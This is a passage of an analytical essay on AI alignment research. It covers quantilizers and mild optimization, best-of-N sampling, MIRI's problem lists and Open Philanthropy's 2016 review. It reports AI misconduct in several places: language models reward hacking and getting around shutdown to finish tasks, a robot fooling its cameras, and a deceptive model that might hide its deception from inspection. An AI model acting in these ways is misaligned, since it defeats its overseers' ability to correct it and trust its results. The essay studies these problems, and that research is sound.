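One group that answered the Center's request for feedback asked what a solution would imply. They supposed that a method could always produce a reporter that never wrongly said "yes", and that correctly said "yes" in at least one case beyond its training examples. Adding the new cases to the examples and repeating the process would let the reporter handle more and more cases. Eventually it might have to decide whether a dog is healthy after surgery that turns its whole body into its mirror image. The dog's organs would work, but it would starve because its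 body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is just as good as the original. The group suspected that no method could tell these cases apart without knowing a lot about human values, but found no proof. Critics replied that the reporter could leave ambiguous cases unanswered. The dispute resembles Arbital's question about carbon-14, which also depends on what people value.

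Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) described how rewards might train a neural network to care about diamonds, and dropped the requirement for a formula. Turner accepted an AI that made a lot of diamond, even if not the maximum. Arbital had asked for a general rule for redefining a goal, and neither Turner nor the Alignment Research Center supplied one.

### From satisficers to quantilizers

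A mild optimizer that has to paint a car pink would paint it and stop, but this behavior is surprisingly hard to specify. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a page imported from Arbital, describes an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the AI can never be quite certain that the first one is pink. Because it prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, it may use up all the energy it can reach to improve the odds.

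A satisficer can stop at a plan that is good enough. But building a maximizer is also a good enough plan, and it might take less effort than the task itself, such as painting a car. The satisficer therefore lacks reflective stability, which is a preference for keeping its present way of deciding.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, while at MIRI. It starts from a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that γ allows.

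The safety guarantee takes only a few steps. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it must divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. An action *a* that it keeps therefore has the probability

Q(a) = γ(a)/q

and an action that it discards has the probability 0. (An action on the boundary may be only partly kept, which lowers its probability.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If q is 0.01 and people would take some harmful action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000. The same limit applies to building a maximizer, if people would rarely do that.

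Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives a limit on expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reported that a quantilizer picking from the top 1% of actions has an expected cost at most 100 times that of following the base distribution. This holds however badly the designers specified the score, as long as costs are never negative.

### Where the guarantee runs out

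The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If people would cause a disaster one time in 100, and the disastrous actions are exactly the ones that score best, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would cause one every time. The limit also applies to good actions. If people would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, the quantilizer finds it at most one time in ten million.

Risk also adds up over repeated choices. A one in 10,000 risk on each of 1,000 independent decisions gives a total risk of about 10%. Linked decisions are worse. Suppose a harmful plan needs three steps, and people would take each with a probability of one in 1,000. They would complete the plan one time in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately could raise each probability to one in ten, and so complete the plan one time in 1,000, a million times as often as people would.

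Choosing a whole plan at once would restore the original limit, but there are soon too many possible plans to search. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), which credits Taylor, gave an efficient algorithm for a simplified case in which costs are independent. Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) studied quantilizers that start from demonstrations, and described their benefit as depending on whether the demonstrations are good enough.

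### The AI Safety Camp teams

AI Safety Camp brings new collaborators together online to work on a research project. Jeremy Gillen led one of its 2023 teams, which worked on "soft optimization", another name for mild optimization. Gillen had already written a post in a different training programme, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which proposed choosing q according to how reliable the AI's picture of its goal is.

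The camp team set out to study variations on the quantilizer but spent most of its time on the foundations of agency and on toy examples. The *AISC team report* models an AI that sees only an estimate of each action's value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably an overestimate. In one example, the true values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and some estimates contained much more error than others. Actions with fairly high estimates were the best choices. Extremely high estimates were mostly error, so the expected true value of those actions fell back towards the average.

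An AI with correct beliefs about the errors could allow for this and maximize safely without mild optimization. The team found that mistaken beliefs brought the problem back. This gives a clear reason to want mild optimization, but the team left experiments with it for later. The main text of their report credits Taylor's quantilizer and does not mention Arbital.

A second project, SatisfIA, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, joined the camp with a proposal in November 2023. By spring 2024 about a dozen people were each working on it a few hours a week. Their agents have no score to maximize. Instead, users give an agent an "aspiration", such as an expected total of 14 apples. At each step the agent considers one action that would lead to too few apples and another that would lead to too many, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the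 expected total 14. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proves that this works if the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration is achievable.

A correct average is not enough for safety. The team pointed out that an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could toss a coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They hoped to avoid such extremes by adding general safety rules, and tried some on an agent that had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest at most six a day. A rule against extreme remaining targets made it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A rule against extreme daily harvests made it do nothing for four days, which forced it to harvest the maximum at the end. Both rules applied to only one step at a time, so the team turned to rules that take later steps into account.

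In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several measures at once. For example, a user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. They proved that the agent meets any achievable request of this kind on average, again assuming a correct model of the world. The computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

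Both SatisfIA texts compare their agents with quantilizers, and the earlier one credits Taylor's 2015 paper. Neither mentions Arbital in its main text. The project also set aside the subproblem that LessWrong's page presents as key. The earlier text acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might get others to do the maximizing, and says that a rule against this is beyond the project's scope. Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) came closer to the subproblem, with rough ideas for goals that depend on the agent's own thinking, but Kinniment presented it only as a possible direction for research.

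### Tests on language models

Researchers now test best-of-N sampling, a close relative of quantilizing, on language models, usually as a remedy for "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing what people want. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a second model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so its probability rises at most N-fold. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 0.01.

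That limit does not prevent reward hacking, because the second model may have overrated the answer with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a softer version that picks one of the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. The designer can adjust how strongly the scores affect the choice, from not at all to always picking the top answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowered the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones.

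*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. Selecting too sharply favored actions with overestimated scores, and selecting too softly wasted useful information. The benefit was modest because no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. The paper traces the method to recent work on language models.

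Sampling in this way needs no special training, but a very small q requires very many samples. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. LessWrong's list of posts on mild optimization also includes a March 2025 report of language models behaving like "runaway optimisers" on simple biological and economic tests, so the behaviour that Yudkowsky illustrated with pink cars has now been studied experimentally.

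## Whether MIRI's problem lists steered the field well

Whether MIRI's lists named real difficulties, whether they led to progress, and whether they directed people better than the alternatives would have are separate questions. A real problem can still be a poor choice if nobody can make headway on it or something else is more urgent. The last question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what people would have done without the lists. The most careful outside assessment of MIRI's research was mainly about progress.

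### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah) and eight outside academics reviewed them. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

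Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects nine of the reviews. They cover three finished papers:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*: how a system that checks proofs can reason about another such system, which reasons about another, to any depth chosen in advance.
- *Inductive Coherence*: how to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, while respecting the logical relations between them.
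- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*: how to predict the results of computations when the answers may arrive very late.

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers' ratings as safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | An "important milestone" that perhaps 20 people in the world could have started on at once | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" |
| Inductive coherence | Neither of the two was much impressed | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
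| Unbounded delays | One found gaps in the proof; another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two | Either "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

Open Philanthropy compared all the research it had reviewed to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. Its advisers strongly agreed that such research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since developed through deep learning, which makes this doubt more serious.

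Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, despite doubting its progress. The funder was unsure of its own assessment, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognize MIRI's early role in publicizing and sharpening the problem of giving AI the right values. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years, mostly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised the fifth result, a method called logical induction. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical.

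Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with much of the criticism. Soares had predicted it, giving the paper on delays an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers and *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance. Soares thought that neither paper was compelling alone, but that the incompatibility of their simple methods was important, and that attempts to combine the advantages of both had led to logical induction.

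Soares thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard it is to align a powerful AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. The first question is still in dispute. Events have favoured the advisers on the second, since the leading systems are neural networks and did not grow out of MIRI's theory.

### What the review says about the index

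None of the five results concerned a problem on the index. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about reflection. Both subjects came from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, and apparently neither had a tagged page. MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda was the closest match to the index, but Open Philanthropy did not review it thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it.

The review is therefore weak evidence about whether shutdown or mild optimization was worth studying, but it suggests that the index pointed newcomers away from MIRI's main research at the time. Someone who chose a tagged problem in 2016 would have had fewer recent MIRI results to build on than someone who chose logical uncertainty. The sample was not neutral, though, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work that favoured newer staff.

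The four advisers had also just helped write their own list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), about accidents in machine learning systems. One of its five problems, avoiding negative side effects, is very close to the index's "low impact" problem. The overlap is some evidence that the difficulty was real and not just a matter of Yudkowsky's taste, but the lists were not fully independent because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI.

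### MIRI's own standard and later judgements

In an email written before the review and published by Soares, Yudkowsky argued that the main benefit of MIRI's work came from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open", rather than from proofs. He wrote that Armstrong's utility indifference had "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because anyone who knew the proposal and its flaw would avoid the same danger. He expected techniques that worked in a real AI to have very simple cores, and took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

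By this standard, a list can succeed before anyone solves a problem on it. The standard favors MIRI, which has few solutions, but we can still check whether later researchers found its problem statements useful. They did find the shutdown problem useful, since Hudson and Thornley worked on recognizable versions of it a decade later. There is less evidence that they found "other-izing" or the non-adversarial principle useful.

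*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares counted early statements of problems such as corrigibility among MIRI's contributions. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", but that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem as a whole. A list of precisely stated subproblems could not show that together they made up the whole problem.

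Soares also reported solving the original version of the tiling agents problem, the second in Yudkowsky's 2013 series, and promised a paper "eventually". MIRI rarely reported solving a problem it had listed. In the same update, MIRI said it would stop sharing most new research by default. Public lists could still attract people, but newcomers could no longer see much of what MIRI was learning.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares says that research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". That research sought a new basis for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. He was not judging the listed problems. MIRI continued to publish work on agent foundations, including Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for describing agents and Kosoy's theory of reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is exactly true.

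However, one reason for giving up is relevant to judging the lists. Soares thought the project was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By their own account, neither MIRI nor anyone else had made enough progress, though they had not decided that corrigibility was a false problem.

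### Yudkowsky's complaint in "AGI Ruin"

In 2022, Yudkowsky published another list, *AGI Ruin*, this time of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that simple, robust solutions can take decades to find, and he expected people to need them on the first critical try. He did not claim that any of the difficulties was impossible to overcome, given 100 years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky also complained that nobody else had written such a list. He thought that agreeing with his list did not make someone his peer, because a peer would have been able to write it from scratch, without prompting. He saw it as a bad sign that apparently nobody had done this in about the previous five years.

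Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, replied with five further difficulties "off the top of my head". One was that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training process, however good the tools for looking inside it, because a deceptive model might have hidden its deception cryptographically. Yudkowsky encouraged Hubinger to turn the reply into a post and keep going for as long as possible, but thought his own list contained more central difficulties. Hubinger had argued that anyone who writes an overview has to include what they believe matters most. If so, part of Yudkowsky's complaint was that others disagreed with him about what was central.

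A ready-made list of problems might encourage passivity. Arbital told newcomers to learn the standard difficulties, pick a subproblem and study why earlier proposals had failed. This trains people to find flaws in answers, but gives them less practice in noticing questions nobody has asked. The index also had no process for readers to propose or dispute problems, and one author wrote almost all the pages.

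Few people may also have noticed such difficulties with or without a list. Hubinger knew MIRI's problems well and still found new ones. Pärnpuu began with an Arbital page and divided its problem into cases that the page had not separated. Nobody has compared people who learned from a list with people who did not, so the harm is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

### Were these the right problems for trained systems?

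Many of the tagged pages imagine an agent that maximizes an explicit score. Modern language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody writes their goals as a formula. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), argued that this makes some of Yudkowsky's favourite problems misleading, such as having an AI copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells and do nothing else of consequence.

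Pope replied that nobody could raise a person to care only about copying a strawberry, and that there may be no process that creates such a mind. In deep learning, how well people can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. They have almost no examples of people copying strawberries, but many of people following instructions or supervising an AI. Pope would therefore train a model on broad aims like these and then direct it to copy the strawberry.

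Pope was responding to a podcast, not Arbital, but the objection applies equally to the diamond maximizer. Solving that problem also requires a way to give an agent one narrow goal, which may be harder than giving it a mixture of ordinary human goals. The objection matters less for the shutdown problem, because a model with many ordinary aims might still have a reason to finish its work before someone turns it off.

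Leopold Aschenbrenner made a broader case for experiment in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), arguing that almost all progress in deep learning had come from trying things, often with crude tricks. Aschenbrenner expected progress in alignment to come the same way. The essay criticized Christiano's later mathematical research, but its argument would also count against much of MIRI's.

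Another criticism, which Christiano had raised about Arbital, is that the lists presented one person's taste as the view of a field. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If that is right, the lists may have attracted some people while MIRI's manner put off others, but nobody has counted either group.

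The best evidence for MIRI's lists is that several of the problems have appeared in trained systems, none of which is an ideal maximizer. Finn's robot fooled its cameras, language models have got around shutdown to finish their tasks, and picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours answers that the scorer has overrated. These cases are good evidence that the lists named real difficulties, but weaker evidence that people needed the lists, since a robotics team can discover by itself that its robot is cheating. In recent tests, the best remedy for the shutdown problem was clearer instructions, which did not obviously draw on MIRI's mathematics.

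Some researchers think the field gave up on theory too soon. One answer in LessWrong's *What’s in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment* says that, beyond the surface of the subject, questions about how agents work are the main barrier to useful progress. In 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett warned that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. If Nguyen and Barnett are right, the old lists may have done harm, but not by drawing too many people into the hardest part of the problem.

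### Where effort goes now

*Orthodox Problems* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) gives a rough picture of current research by linking research agendas to thirteen problems adapted from a 2023 list by David "davidad" Dalrymple. The table below compares six of these problems with the Arbital index.

| Problem | Linked agendas | Closest tagged pages |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training fail in new situations | 29 | Identifying ambiguous inductions |
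| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | No direct counterpart |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | The pages on identifying goals, in part |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | No direct counterpart |
| Different goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals | 8 | Averting instrumental pressures |
| An AI has reasons to resist correction | 6 | Corrigibility; shutdown problem |

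The index had a page on a problem closely related to the most popular one. But five of the sixteen tagged pages were about correction and shutdown, which only six agendas now address. Far more address supervision, and Arbital's page on informed oversight apparently never had the tag.

These figures cannot show whether the field has neglected correction or sensibly moved on. They count agendas, not people, and agendas differ greatly in size. For example, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 17 papers and an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers under a single agenda, which studies how training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it behave badly in general. The figures also depend on which problems were chosen, and the review calls its list "noncanonical".

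Some newer lists come with funding. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on questions that it groups by discipline, including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement* (2025), a call for proposals from one of the project's Canadian partners, calls for research on how to prevent AI systems from taking or attempting actions that threaten collective security, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. Most of the index belongs under the second aim. The first also covers monitoring and containment, which can be useful even if nobody knows how to give an AI good goals.

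This arrangement avoids some of the index's weaknesses. An economist can find a suitable question without first accepting Yudkowsky's picture of AI, and a grant can pay for the work. In 2016, MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that it would like to offer $5 million in prizes for open technical questions, once it had covered its own budget and reserves. Others have tried to involve more people in writing such lists. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, invited contributions for an alignment theory conference and had already gathered questions or directions from two research groups. But funders have their own preferences too, and a poorly chosen list can mislead more people when grants are attached to it.

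### Crisp problems and AI researchers

Yudkowsky's tag required a problem to be "relatively crisply stated". A precise statement used to help a graduate student get started. It matters more now because AI agents can prove difficult theorems and write large programs when someone specifies the task exactly, so a precise statement might be enough for an agent to solve the problem.

The machine might solve a problem other than the intended one. Thornley's three conditions for shutdown are much easier to check than a general request for a correctable AI, but an AI could satisfy all three without solving the upkeep problem. A precise statement must therefore also match the intended problem, and a proof checker can't confirm that match because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from the statement.

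A LessWrong member ran into this difficulty in 2026 while trying to reduce each open problem in alignment to a true-or-false proposition. With help from an AI model, the member wrote many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The exercise suggested some useful distinctions, such as dividing corrigibility into two problems, whether people's ability to correct the AI survives under pressure and whether the channel they use for corrections is free from manipulation.

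One argument for this division used debate, a proposed method in which two AIs argue and a judge picks the winner. The Lean code proved that a debate reaches the truth if the judge is right about the claims it has to settle, and that a single error by the judge can reverse the result. A commenter objected that the first proof used a version of debate that was not in the original paper and was so simple that the judge could find the answer without debaters. The commenter said the second proof was trivial because it covered only one example in which a wrong judge gave a wrong result, and that another theorem seemed to be a statement about whole numbers with variables named after debate terms. The commenter was also suspicious of how often the code declared axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

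The author conceded most of this and explained that the propositions connecting the problems were axioms because they were hypotheses for people to examine. That is a reasonable use of Lean, but it means the computer had not checked the part that matters most to alignment. The commenter thought that genuinely reducing an open problem to a proposition could be important, but doubted that this method had done so.

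Experts do not always agree on which precise problems deserve attention. When two of Open Philanthropy's advisers read the same paper on reflection, one found it about as promising as other safety research, while the other felt "really unexcited" about it. Yudkowsky's list left out five difficulties that Hubinger considered important. AI agents may make a good list more valuable, but a single expert's list will probably include some choices that other experts would reject.
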